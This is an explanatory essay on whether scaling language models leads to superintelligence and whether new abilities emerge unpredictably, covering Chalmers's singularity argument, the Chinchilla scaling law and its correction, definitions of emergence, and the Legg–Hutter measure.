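# Does scaling up AI lead to superintelligence, and do new abilities arrive unpredictably?

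## The argument and the terms it uses

In artificial intelligence (AI), scaling means increasing a model's size, its training data and the computation devoted to it. It is one of the main ways developers have improved large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Some researchers and campaigners expect scaling to lead to superintelligence, meaning intelligence far beyond that of the best human minds. Many of them also expect it to produce abilities that nobody foresaw. Together, these expectations support the warning that a developer could build a catastrophically dangerous system by scaling up existing methods and discover the danger too late.

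The warning has circulated mostly in short forms. In 2023, more than 1,000 technology leaders signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause on giant AI experiments. Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* quotes the letter's description of a "dangerous race to ever-larger unpredictable black-box models with emergent capabilities". *The Compendium*, which argues online for taking extinction risk seriously, concedes that humanity has no formal theory of intelligence and bases its argument instead on how rapidly AI's abilities have grown. It concludes that an AI able to do everything a person can do on a computer, including AI research, would quickly reach superintelligence.

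Written out in steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. Intelligence is a process, and people can build machines that carry it out.
2. People can extend a method that reaches human-level intelligence until it goes well past that level.
3. Scaling is such a method.
4. Scaling brings abilities and behaviour that nobody can foresee.
5. So developers may create a dangerous system before they know that it is one.

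Premises 1 and 2 are largely philosophical. IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* traces premise 1 to the conjecture, in the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. Some philosophers object that a machine might reproduce human behaviour and still lack understanding or consciousness. This objection matters little to an argument about risk. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, measures intelligence only by behaviour because, he argues, systems with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were conscious.

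Premise 2 depends on the definition of an extendible method, Chalmers's term for one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. *Extensibility argument for greater-than-human intelligence*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, reports his view that the first steps of the argument follow directly from most definitions of the term. The argument then depends on whether any real method fits the definition. Premise 3 claims that scaling does, which is an empirical claim that Chalmers did not make. In 2010 he thought that software was the bottleneck, that nobody had come close to the right algorithms, and that hardware trends were a poor guide. A reader can accept his reasoning and still doubt that larger language models will lead to superintelligence.

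Premise 4 is also empirical, and it seems to conflict with premise 3. People are confident that scaling will keep working because its results have been regular, but the alarm about scaling comes from results that were irregular. Both premises can be true if some results of scaling are regular and others are not. According to a research memo from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, general performance improves predictably as models grow, but developers cannot tell in advance which specific behaviours will appear.

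Premise 4 alone does not establish the conclusion, because developers can test a model between training and release, and the tests might reveal an ability that nobody predicted. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, gives reasons not to rely on such tests. They can generally show that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one, and good tests take time. After the model GPT-4 was released, researchers needed almost a year to develop and run trials of whether it helped people plan biological attacks, which it did not seem to do. A model well below human level in most respects could still be dangerous if it became good at breaking into computer systems, so part of the warning could hold without superintelligence, even if premises 2 and 3 are false.

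### How developers make a language model

A language model is a large mathematical function that takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). These probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are numbers that start out random. Current models have billions or trillions of them. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the developer's software feeds the model passages from a vast body of text and compares its probabilities with the token that actually came next. An algorithm called backpropagation works out, for each parameter, whether raising or lowering it slightly would have made the right token more probable. The software then adjusts all the parameters a little and moves on to the next passage. Trained models pick up the rules of grammar and facts, such as that apples grow on trees, without anyone programming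 them in.

Loss is the score that training reduces. For a single token, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of one in a hundred gives a loss of 4.6. The model's loss is the average of these values over a large amount of text.

Compute is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes. Running one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens therefore takes roughly 6 × N × D operations. Because better algorithms get the same result from fewer operations, forecasters also use effective compute, which counts an efficiency gain as if it were extra hardware. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI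 to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate its growth by multiplying three yearly factors: 1.5 for cheaper hardware, 2.5 for larger investment and 3 for better algorithms. The product is 11.25, which they round down to about tenfold a year.

After pretraining, a model is good at continuing text but unreliable at following instructions. Developers address this in post-training, where they train the model further on examples of good answers and use reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The score may come from human raters or from an automatic check, such as whether the answer to a mathematics problem is correct. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) describes a newer class of "large reasoning models" that combine this kind of training with search while answering. Such a model may write out a long chain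 of intermediate steps, or try several solutions and keep the best. The operations it uses to do this are called test-time compute.

Developers can thus improve results at more than one stage, and some of the gains need no training. CSET notes that asking a model to think step by step can make it much better at mathematical tasks. The size of the pretraining run therefore only partly indicates what the finished product can do.

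### The Chinchilla formula

The best-known scaling law, a fitted formula for loss, describes pretraining alone. It comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who wanted to know how to divide a fixed compute budget between a larger model and more data. They trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and fitted this equation to the results:

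L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that a perfect predictor would still have, because nobody can foresee every next word of a text. The term with N is the penalty for using a model of limited size, and the term with D is the penalty for training it on limited data. The published constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. With these exponents, ten times as many parameters divide the size penalty by about 2.2, and ten times as much data divides the data penalty by about 1.9. Further increases continue to shrink the penalties but never bring them to zero.

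To test their advice, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, which took about 6 × 10^23 operations. The published constants give it a loss of about 1.94. A model with ten times the parameters and ten times the data would need 100 times the compute and have a loss of about 1.81. The typical (geometric mean) probability assigned to the right token would rise from about 14% to about 16%.

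In 2024 the constants turned out to be wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original data points by reading the colours of dots in a published chart, then fitted the equation again. The original fit had two faults. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 was enough to inflate the data penalty by about 13% for a typical data set, and the fitting software had stopped before it reached the best values. The same early stop had produced error margins so narrow that the team would have needed some 600,000 training runs to justify them. The corrected equation is L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658. For the worked example, the two versions compare as follows, with the floor first, then the size penalty, then the data penalty:

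| Constants | 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | 700 billion parameters, 14 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Published, 2022 | 1.690 + 0.083 + 0.163 = 1.94 | 1.690 + 0.038 + 0.086 = 1.81 |
| Corrected, 2024 | 1.817 + 0.081 + 0.075 = 1.97 | 1.817 + 0.037 + 0.032 = 1.89 |

The two equations give similar total losses for Chinchilla itself, but they differ more on how much further scaling could reduce the loss. Chinchilla's loss is about 0.25 above the floor with the published constants and about 0.16 above it with the corrected ones, so correcting a modest fitting error removed about a third of the improvement that scaling could still deliver. Extrapolating such a curve far beyond its data is likely to produce errors like this. Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledged that they had only two comparable training runs at large scale and that they saw signs of the trend bending.

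The practical advice from Hoffmann and colleagues held up better than their constants. Earlier work had suggested putting most of any new compute into larger models, and GPT-3 and Gopher, two leading models of the time, had been trained on only one or two tokens per parameter. Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing model size and training data in equal proportion. The corrected fit by Besiroglu and colleagues gives an optimum of about 20 tokens per parameter, which is the ratio used for Chinchilla, while the faulty constants implied about 70. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the 20-to-1 rule only minimises training loss for a fixed training budget. Developers now often train a small model on far more data, because a small model is cheaper to run. There is also a newer formula, in *Skaling* (2026), which on one data set has about a third of the Chinchilla formula's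 error when extended to larger models, though the two are nearly level on the most distant extrapolations in the same data.

The equation has no term for arithmetic, coding or any other task that people care about. Its output is an average over all kinds of text, and a small change in the average can hide large changes in particular skills. Chinchilla, for example, used the same compute as Gopher, a model four times its size, and predicted text better in every part of The Pile, a large and varied text collection. On MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, Chinchilla averaged 67.6% against Gopher's 60.0%, but it did worse than Gopher in four subjects, including college mathematics and formal logic. Premise 4 concerns this relationship between average loss and performance on individual tasks.

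### Three meanings of "emergence"

People usually call the unforeseen abilities "emergent", a word with several meanings. The oldest comes from the study of complex systems. In a 1972 essay, "More Is Different", the physicist Philip Anderson argued that entirely new properties appear at each level of complexity, and that extrapolating from a few particles will not explain them. McKenzie (2025), in *Emergence*, a survey running from physics to sociology, summarizes this idea as novelty, meaning that the whole has a property its parts lack. For example, water is wet, but a single water molecule is not. McKenzie adds that writers often associate emergence with unpredictability and sudden change, but that nobody has shown either to be necessary or sufficient for novelty. Language models have emergent properties in this sense, as do ant colonies and markets, but a regulator can't infer from this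 whether the next model will be a surprise.

A narrower usage calls an ability emergent if a system learned it without anyone designing it. Engineers can explain a car part by part because people designed each part to do a particular job. With a neural network, they specify only the basic structure and the training algorithm, and then have to find out what the result can do. Its abilities are, in CSET's phrase, "discovered, not designed", so all of them are emergent in this sense. But developers can foresee an ability they didn't design. If they train a model on a lot of French, they can be confident that it will handle French, although nobody programmed it to.

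Premise 4 needs something stronger, namely abilities that appear suddenly as models grow and that nobody could have predicted from smaller ones. Jason Wei and colleagues, most of them then at Google, popularized this usage in 2022. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and added that extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted it. CSET observes that the first half of this definition includes neither suddenness nor unpredictability, although the paper's claims depend on both.

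Suddenness and unpredictability don't always occur together. Water freezes abruptly but at a known temperature, while a skill can improve gradually and still surprise everyone if nobody thought to measure it. Unpredictability leaves developers unprepared, and suddenness gives them less time to react once they notice the change.

Much of the public confusion comes from switching between these meanings. CSET cites a voiceover on the American television programme *60 Minutes*, which said that some AI systems were teaching themselves skills nobody expected them to have. No scientific definition of emergence has included self-teaching. The switch can be subtler in serious writing, where an author shows that nobody designed an ability, which is nearly always true, and treats this as proof that nobody could have predicted it.

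David Krakauer, John Krakauer and Melanie Mitchell, whom Berti and colleagues quote, apply a stricter standard for emergence, under which a jump in test scores is not sufficient evidence. They require a change inside the model, and researchers should be able to find a simpler internal mechanism that predicts the behaviour without reference to the individual parameters. An ability could meet this standard even if its test scores rose smoothly.

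Premise 4 covers behaviour as well as ability, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other. An ability is something a model can do when someone asks. An emergent behaviour is a tendency to act in a way that developers neither trained for nor foresaw. For example, a model may be able to write a convincing lie on request but have no tendency to lie to its users.

### Human-level AI and superintelligence

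The other half of the argument concerns two levels of intelligence, human and far above human. Definitions of human-level AI, often called artificial general intelligence or AGI, are similar. Chalmers requires a system at least as intelligent as an average human. Genewein and colleagues require roughly median human performance on most cognitive tasks, and say that the first system to reach this level will already be superhuman at many of them.

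Phrases like "human level" and "far beyond" suggest that every mind can be ranked on a single scale. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* observes that even talk of an exponential "intelligence explosion" can rely on this idea, because plotting intelligence against time requires such a scale. A system that writes excellent code but fails at tasks a child finds easy has no obvious place on it. Chalmers acknowledges the assumption of a single scale and adopts it as a simplification. Genewein and colleagues base the scale on the Legg–Hutter score, a theoretical measure that averages an agent's performance over all computable tasks and gives simpler tasks more weight. They use the score to guide their thinking and do not apply it literally.

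Definitions of superintelligence differ much more. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) defined it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" in nearly all fields, among them social skills, wisdom and creative work in science. The comparison is with individuals. He explicitly excluded companies and the scientific community. They can do things no individual can, but they are not intellects, and they do badly at some things any person can do. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

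Chalmers defined a superintelligence as a system at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The comparison conveys how large the gap is but gives no unit for measuring it, and it is hard to say what test would show that a system had crossed it.

Genewein and colleagues use a kind of standard that Bostrom excluded. They define superintelligence as a system that outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. As an example, they imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working for ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. A superintelligence would reliably beat them, perhaps in a tenth of the time or less. The experts are limited to 2010 technology because they could otherwise build a superintelligence first and have it solve the problem.

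The choice of definition affects how strong premise 2 must be. Genewein and colleagues allow a single superintelligence to consist of millions of copies working in parallel, so a developer might meet their definition partly by running more copies of a very good system and running them faster. Chalmers counts speed separately from intelligence, so for him a faster copy of a human-level mind is still human-level. Extra computing power could therefore produce superintelligence in Genewein and colleagues' sense without producing any single mind as far beyond humans as humans are beyond mice.

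## The case that intelligence can be extended past the human level

Chalmers's 2010 defence of premise 2 is still the most careful. He divided the route to superintelligence into three claims. The equivalence premise is that there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human. The extension premise is that people will soon afterwards build AI+, his name for AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human. The amplification premise is that AI+ will soon lead to superintelligence, because each generation of machines will design a better one, a process the statistician I. J. Good called an "intelligence explosion".

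Chalmers allowed centuries for human-level AI to arrive and decades for each later step. He also added the condition "absent defeaters", meaning that nothing stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. A nuclear war, an energy shortage or a decision to halt research would be a defeater. If a method stopped producing smarter systems, that would show that the extension premise was false for that method, and would not count as a defeater.

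### Reaching the human level

One argument for the equivalence premise starts from the brain. Chalmers calls the brain a machine because, as in every other organ, its parts obey physical laws and interact in lawful ways. He expects people will eventually be able to emulate it, which means simulating its internal processes closely enough to approximate a person's patterns of behaviour. Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour in this argument, so such an emulation would count as human-level AI.

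Several philosophers and scientists have denied that a computer could match human intelligence. J. R. Lucas argued from Gödel's theorem that humans are more sophisticated than any machine, and Roger Penrose holds that the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm captures. Chalmers replies that his argument does not require a conventional computer. Even if Penrose is right, these processes are part of nature, and engineers might build a device that uses them. A stronger objection is that something nonphysical affects what the brain does and that nobody could reproduce it. Chalmers, who is sympathetic to some forms of dualism about consciousness, sees little evidence for this view but does not rule it out.

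His other argument starts from evolution, which produced human intelligence without any foresight. People can plan, so they should in principle be able to produce intelligence much faster. But evolution may have been extraordinarily lucky. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out that our own existence is poor evidence against such luck. Even if intelligence arose on only one planet in a trillion, everyone able to ask the question would be living on such a planet. The separate evolution of intelligence in octopuses is better evidence, because we could have existed without it. In a 2012 reply to his critics, Chalmers accepted that these doubts were serious enough to give evolution a secondary role and rely mainly on the emulation argument.

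Emulation supports the claim that human-level AI is possible much better than it supports any date for it. Chalmers guessed that simulating individual brain cells well would take until the end of this century, with another century for the remaining details of the brain and one more after that for the body and its surroundings. Meanwhile, language models have come to match or exceed people at many tasks, though their developers never tried to copy a brain. Emulation matters to the argument about scaling mainly because it gives a reason to think no law of nature restricts human-level intelligence to biology.

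### What makes a method extendible

Chalmers's case for going further than the human level has three steps:

1. If there is human-level AI, people will have produced it by an extendible method.
2. If they produced it by an extendible method, they will soon be able to extend that method.
3. Extending the method will yield AI+.

Steps 2 and 3 follow from the definition of an extendible method, so the argument depends on step 1, which is not trivial. A method can reach human-level intelligence and have no obvious way to go higher. Biological reproduction, for example, reliably creates human-level intelligence, but as Chalmers notes, better sex doesn't produce more intelligent babies. Genetic engineering might one day make reproduction extendible.

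Brain emulation has a similar problem. It aims to copy a particular brain, so once the copy behaves like the original, further accuracy adds nothing to its intelligence. To exceed the original's intelligence, researchers would have to do something else, such as modifying the emulated brain or running many emulations together on fast hardware.

Chalmers classes machine learning as an extendible method, along with direct programming and artificial evolution. Programmers can nearly always improve a program. In a single sentence on machine learning, he expected that if a learning system reached the human level, its makers would soon be able to improve the learning algorithm and extend the learning process. Developers of language models later did roughly this, finding more efficient algorithms and training larger models for longer on more data.

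An emulation is meant to reproduce the original brain, whereas a learning algorithm improves a score, which may have room above the human level. Whether it does depends on what the score measures. A system that learns only to imitate people might be no more likely to surpass them than an emulation is, while a system that learns to win games or produce correct proofs has a goal that isn't defined by human performance. Chalmers's general category of machine learning is too broad to settle which kinds of learning could be extended past the human level.

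He adds that if the first human-level AI comes from a method that can't be extended, researchers could use that AI to look for a better method. Emulated brains, for example, could work at high speed on AI research, and experiments on them could reveal how human cognition works. This makes step 1 easier to accept, but it means that human-level AI and AI beyond that level could come from different methods.

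The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that no method is extendible without limit. Chalmers answered that he needs only a small, finite extension, enough to get from AI to AI+. He does not expect a single method to lead all the way from human-level AI to superintelligence, and he thinks more intelligent systems would find new methods along the way. Premise 2, as people use it in warnings about scaling, is the stronger claim that one method can take AI well past the human level. Chalmers's extension premise would be true if scaling produced a system slightly better than the best human and then stopped.

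A teacher at one of Chalmers's talks in Berkeley offered a parallel that shows how easily such an argument can go wrong. Suppose we taught someone to be a "superteacher", better than all existing teachers. Since teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, the superteacher could train still better ones, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Chalmers thinks the parallel is worth studying, and he notes that although people can certainly train ordinary teachers, no simple extension of the usual methods seems likely to produce a superteacher. We need facts about the methods of AI development to tell whether it is different.

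### Whether anyone needs to understand intelligence

Early writers on superintelligence generally assumed that people would understand the mind better before they built a machine that surpassed it. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good wrote that designing such a machine would require a better understanding of the human brain, human thought or both. Much later, in his response to Chalmers, the engineer Igor Aleksander went further, arguing that designing a system of greater than human intelligence would require complete self-knowledge and a complete cognitive psychology, which nobody has.

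Chalmers replied that neither artificial evolution nor machine learning requires self-knowledge, since both can reach intelligence by a route unlike the human one. Even to emulate the brain, researchers wouldn't need the theory first. They could copy the brain by brute force, then work out how it thinks by experimenting on the copy. On this version of the argument, people need to know how to improve a method, which is much easier than knowing why it works.

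Modern training fits this description. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, says that developers grow AIs rather than design them. MIRI's *The Problem* quotes Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of deep learning, who told *60 Minutes* that people had designed only the learning algorithm, which was "a bit like designing the principle of evolution". The resulting networks do things well for reasons their makers don't really understand. MIRI concludes that companies can keep releasing more capable systems without knowing why a system makes a given choice, and that they have little ability to predict what the next generation can do.

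*The Compendium*, by Leahy, Alfour and colleagues, similarly describes AI development as a brute-force approach limited by resources rather than insights. The Future of Life Institute's podcast episode about the document, *Connor Leahy on Why Humanity Risks Extinction from AGI*, has a segment titled "AI is grown, not written", followed by one on the need for a science of intelligence. Leahy and colleagues think the lack of such a science makes the situation more dangerous.

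*Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, on the companion website to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that intelligence can probably be understood. Human brains evolved for tasks like chipping handaxes, yet they could also invent nuclear reactors. They could not have done this if every task needed its own machinery, as building a hive does for a bee, so there must be some general pattern for science to find. Programmers also understand every part of the chess computer Deep Blue, because they wrote it by hand. But recent progress has come from growing AI systems instead, and the book's warning applies whether or not anyone eventually works out the theory.

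The lack of a theory also weakens the argument. An aircraft engineer who understands lift can say why a larger wing will help and when it will stop helping, while an AI developer who has only a record of past improvements has to assume that they will continue. The idea that AI is "grown" therefore removes the old objection that we would have to understand minds before building superintelligence, but it also removes one possible reason to be confident that the current method will get there.

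### How much room there is above the brain

Human brains developed under constraints that have little to do with the limits of intelligence. MIRI gives the example of the birth canal, which limited brain size because it can widen only so far before it interferes with walking upright. Neurons are also slow. A modern transistor can switch at least ten million times faster than a neuron can fire, although MIRI concedes that computers are still far less energy efficient than brains.

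Even the physical limit on energy use leaves a great deal of room for improvement on the human brain. Genewein and colleagues list Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, among the hard limits on any intelligent system. At body temperature, that minimum is about 3 × 10^−21 joules. A brain runs on roughly 20 watts, enough for nearly 7 × 10^21 erasures a second at the minimum. If all of its 86 billion or so neurons fired 200 times a second, there would be fewer than 2 × 10^13 firings a second, several hundred million times less. The comparison is crude because one firing does much more than erase a bit, but the correction would have to be enormous to put the brain close to the physical limit. Present-day chips also use far more energy than the minimum.

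Genewein and colleagues describe six advantages that digital systems have over brains, all of which grow as computers improve. Some concern an individual system, which can take in information quickly (a current language model can read several books in seconds), think faster on faster hardware, and have a far larger working memory. It also isn't tied to a particular machine, so its operators can move it to a better one.

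The remaining advantages matter most when there are many systems. Operators can copy a digital mind exactly, including everything it has learned, whereas a human expert may spend years training a successor and still pass on only part of what they know. Operators can start or stop copies as needed, and the copies can share what they learn. If they are versions of the same neural network, the developer can average the parameter changes that each one's experiences would produce and apply the result to all of them.

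Digital minds may also have disadvantages. The computer scientist Neil Lawrence argues that people form deep, abstract models of the world because they communicate so slowly. They have to compress what they know to share it, and predict other people from very little information. A machine with a fast connection has less need for such abstractions and might not develop them. Genewein and colleagues reply that training on human writing seems to teach models many human abstractions, but they are unsure whether this is enough.

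These advantages would not make a superintelligence all-powerful. However quickly it could think, cell cultures would still take time to grow and factories would still take time to build. Some mathematical questions also have no general procedure for answering them. The advantages should help most with work that is mainly thinking and least with work that depends on slow experiments.

### The Legg–Hutter measure and AIXI

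Talk of room above the human level assumes that intelligence has levels at all. The most ambitious attempt to make that precise is the Legg–Hutter score. It treats an intelligent agent as something that acts in an environment, observes what happens and collects rewards. An environment might be a chessboard or a simulated economy, provided that a computer program could in principle generate it. In Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's notation, the score of an agent π is:

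Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every computable environment μ. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to earn in that environment, on a scale with a fixed maximum. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. Because of the factor 2^(−K(μ)), an environment whose program is ten bits shorter than another's counts 1,024 times as much. An agent earns a high score by doing well across many different environments, so an agent that excels at only one game scores poorly.

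AIXI is the theoretical agent with the highest possible score. It starts with every computable hypothesis about its environment and gives simpler ones a higher initial probability. As observations come in, it updates these probabilities using Bayes's rule. It then chooses the actions with the highest expected long-run reward. It needs no separate rule for exploration, because it explores whenever it expects the information to increase its reward later. A specialised agent can score higher in a particular environment, but no agent can have a higher weighted average score across all environments.

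Nobody can build AIXI, because it would have to consider every possible program, including those that run forever, and no general procedure can identify which ones those are. But programmers can write algorithms that approximate it and provably improve with more computing time. These algorithms form a continuum of intelligence with AIXI at the upper end, and nothing in the mathematics makes the human level a natural stopping point.

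The theory is much less informative about how hard it is to move along the continuum. Brute-force approximations to AIXI need very rapidly growing amounts of compute for each steady gain in score, so they are useless in practice. The score can't be computed, so nobody can say where humans fall on it. The theory's results also depend on which programming language defines the complexity K, and an average over all computable worlds may not be a good guide to performance in ours. Genewein and colleagues compare the theory to thermodynamics, which sets limits on engines but does not show how to build one. They see a connection with language models, since predicting text from a vast and varied collection resembles a limited version of how AIXI predicts its environment, but they call the resulting arguments for today's methods neither complete nor conclusive.

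### Whether humans are near a limit

A critic can accept all this and still suspect that humans are close to the highest level of intelligence that matters. Chalmers considers three versions of this objection. Humans might be about as intelligent as any system can be. They might be at a local maximum, where higher levels exist but no series of small improvements leads there. Or higher levels might be reachable in principle, but humans might not be clever enough to build anything that reaches them.

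Chalmers's main reply to the idea of an absolute limit is that evolution produced human intelligence recently and was not directed toward a maximum, so it would be a surprising coincidence if it had just reached one. McDermott, who doubted that superintelligence was possible, agreed that the minimum intelligence needed for civilization was unlikely to be the maximum possible. In Edge's *Is Superintelligence Impossible?*, a conversation with the philosopher Daniel Dennett, Chalmers adds that the hundred billion or so human minds that have existed occupy only a tiny corner of the space of possible minds. This is limited support for superintelligence, because many of the other possible minds could be merely different from ours or less intelligent.

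The possibility of a local maximum is harder to dismiss, and Chalmers's reply is partly geometrical. On a landscape with two dimensions, a walker at the top of a small hill has to go down in every direction. A mind can vary in an enormous number of ways, and it is at a local maximum only if every small change would make it worse. The more ways it can vary, the less likely that seems. Designers can also go straight to a promising design far from the current one, without building a working version of everything in between. Chalmers calls this "hill-leaping", and evolution cannot do it. Neither point proves that any particular method has a path to greater intelligence. A learning algorithm that improves a network by small adjustments climbs hills, so any leaps have to come from its designers.

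Results in narrow domains are evidence against a general ceiling at the human level. MIRI points to AlphaGo Zero, which in three days went from knowing nothing about the board game Go to playing far better than any person, without studying human games. Go suits this kind of training because it has exact rules and an undisputed winner, so the program could create and score its own practice. Mathematics is more demanding. Genewein and colleagues cite OpenAI's proof that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up in finite time. They also cite candidate refutations, by OpenAI and Anthropic, of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central conjecture about the difficulty of logic problems. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that OpenAI's refutation came with a machine-checked proof. Generations of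 specialists had failed to settle either question. These results took a great deal of compute, and they do not show that any single model is better than humans at everything. But anyone who thinks that humans are at the limit of intelligence has to explain why the limit does not apply to mathematics.

### Whether there is one quantity to extend

Many researchers deny that "intelligence" names a single thing. People who do well on one kind of cognitive test tend to do well on others, and psychologists often attribute this to a general factor called *g*. The statistician Cosma Shalizi has argued that *g* is a statistical artefact. Even if it is real, the correlations behind it hold among people, whose brains all have roughly the same design, and may not hold among machines. A person who can prove a difficult theorem can usually count the objects in a picture, but a machine that can prove the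 theorem may not be able to.

Chalmers responds by restating his argument with two capacities, G and H, in place of intelligence. G is a capacity that a system can use to create other systems with more G. Programming ability is a plausible example, since good programmers can write programs that write better programs. H is a capacity that people care about for its own sake, such as the ability to do science or to make weapons. The argument then assumes that people can create systems with more G than they have themselves, that increases in G bring proportionate increases in the ability to create more G, and that enough G brings more H. The second assumption belongs to the amplification premise, and Chalmers considers it the most contestable part of his case.

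The link between G and H can be quite weak. In Chalmers's formal version, G "loosely tracks" H if, for every level of H, there is some level of G that guarantees a system will exceed that level of H. H can lag far behind G and needn't rise every time G does. The link needs to hold only for some type of system that people or machines could keep creating. It can also be indirect. In Chalmers's example, greater skill at programming probably does not make a system happier, but it might make the system better at creating happy systems.

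This restatement answers the objection, but its conclusion is less sweeping. Progress in one domain no longer implies superintelligence in virtually every domain. Someone has to show, for each capacity, that it rises along with whatever the method improves, and Chalmers calls this a substantive open question. But a warning about catastrophe can often rest on growth in only the capacities that make a system dangerous. A machine far better than any person at science, persuasion and breaking into computers would be alarming even if it were bad at unrelated tasks, such as judging music.

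Dennett raised the related worry that any measure people devise will centre on human concerns. Chalmers replied that such a measure would at least capture something people care about, so a result stated in its terms would still be significant.

### The claim that humans are already universal

Another objection accepts that machines can outperform people but denies that they can be more intelligent in kind. In *The Beginning of Infinity*, the physicist David Deutsch argues that humans are "universal explainers", able in principle to create and understand any explanation that anyone could. Similarly, given enough time and memory, any general-purpose computer can run any program that another can, so a newer computer may be faster but cannot compute anything an older one could not. If minds are like this, machines can surpass us in speed and memory, both of which we can also improve with tools,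 but there is no higher level of understanding for them to reach.

Supporters of this view can argue that the usual digital advantages, which are faster processing, more memory, exact copying and shared experience, are improvements in equipment. They let a system carry out familiar mental operations on a larger scale, but none is obviously a new kind of thinking. Supporters add that experts can generally explain their ideas to a motivated learner who has enough time. They ask why anyone should regard a machine's conclusion as the product of intelligence if it were impossible to explain even to such a learner.

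Chalmers answered a similar argument in 2012, when the logician Selmer Bringsjord tried to use classes of computation to show that ordinary AI could never lead to superintelligence. Chalmers replied that we can infer little about a system's intelligence from its computational class. Mice, apes, ordinary people and Einstein may all belong to the same class, yet they differ enormously in intelligence. This is a good answer to anyone who relies only on the universality of computers. It does not fully answer Deutsch, who can say that people crossed a threshold that mice did not. But ordinary people and Einstein are both past Deutsch's threshold, and Einstein explained far more in his lifetime than most people do.

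The phrase "in principle" also obscures how much depends on finding an answer in reasonable time. Suppose solving a problem means searching through combinations of yes-or-no choices. Each additional choice doubles the work, so a machine 1,000 times faster can handle only about ten more choices by brute force. Genewein and colleagues argue that brute-force search fails in nearly every realistic domain, including chess, and that breakthroughs come from searching more efficiently, with better heuristics and better guesses about where to look. Speed would not explain how a machine solved problems with hundreds more choices than people could manage. The machine would have to be better at judging where to look, which is much of what people ordinarily mean by intelligence.

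Even if machines can only have better equipment, that could be enough for the argument about risk. Chalmers imagines a being that could do in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project did in five years. It would work about 160 million times as fast as a person while doing the work of hundreds of people at once. He suggests the gap between us and such a being would be at least as large as the gap between a human and a dog. Enough fast human-level systems working together could also meet Genewein and colleagues' definition of superintelligence.

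Universality would, however, affect oversight. If Deutsch is right, people could eventually follow any of a superintelligence's reasoning, so a patient human reviewer could in principle check it. But a reviewer who needed a year to understand one second of the machine's work would finish far too late to intervene.

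## The case that scale is the method that will do it

Chalmers's argument does not identify the method that will take AI past the human level. People who think it will be scaling appeal first to the history of the field. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods that exploit computing power had ended up far ahead of methods built on human knowledge. Researchers would write what they knew about a problem into their programs, which helped at first. Then progress levelled off, and a cruder program that used much more computation overtook theirs.

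The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to give programs an understanding of the game. Search also succeeded in Go about 20 years later, combined with self-play. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. Sutton attributes these results to the exponentially falling cost of computation, which means that a method able to use more computation will eventually have more to use. Search and learning were the only methods that seemed to him to scale without limit.

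These examples show that methods relying on computation beat hand-coded knowledge over decades in which researchers also invented better ways to search and learn. They do not show that any particular method, such as training language models on text, will keep improving. *1.4 Scaling*, a chapter of an online AI safety textbook, adds that Sutton's lesson leaves plenty of room for human ingenuity. The transformer, the network design behind current language models, was a clever invention, but it has no knowledge of language built in. It is a general way of finding patterns, and it gets better with more compute and data.

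### Scaling curves and GPT-3

In 2020 Jared Kaplan, who later co-founded Anthropic, and colleagues at OpenAI turned the general lesson into a formula. They found that loss fell along a smooth power law as they increased model size, data or compute, provided that the other inputs did not limit the model. On a power law, every tenfold increase in the input multiplies the loss by the same factor. OpenAI's fit for its GPT-3 models that year was L = 2.57 × C^(−0.048), where L is the loss and C is compute in petaflop/s-days (one is about 8.6 × 10^19 operations), so ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 10%.

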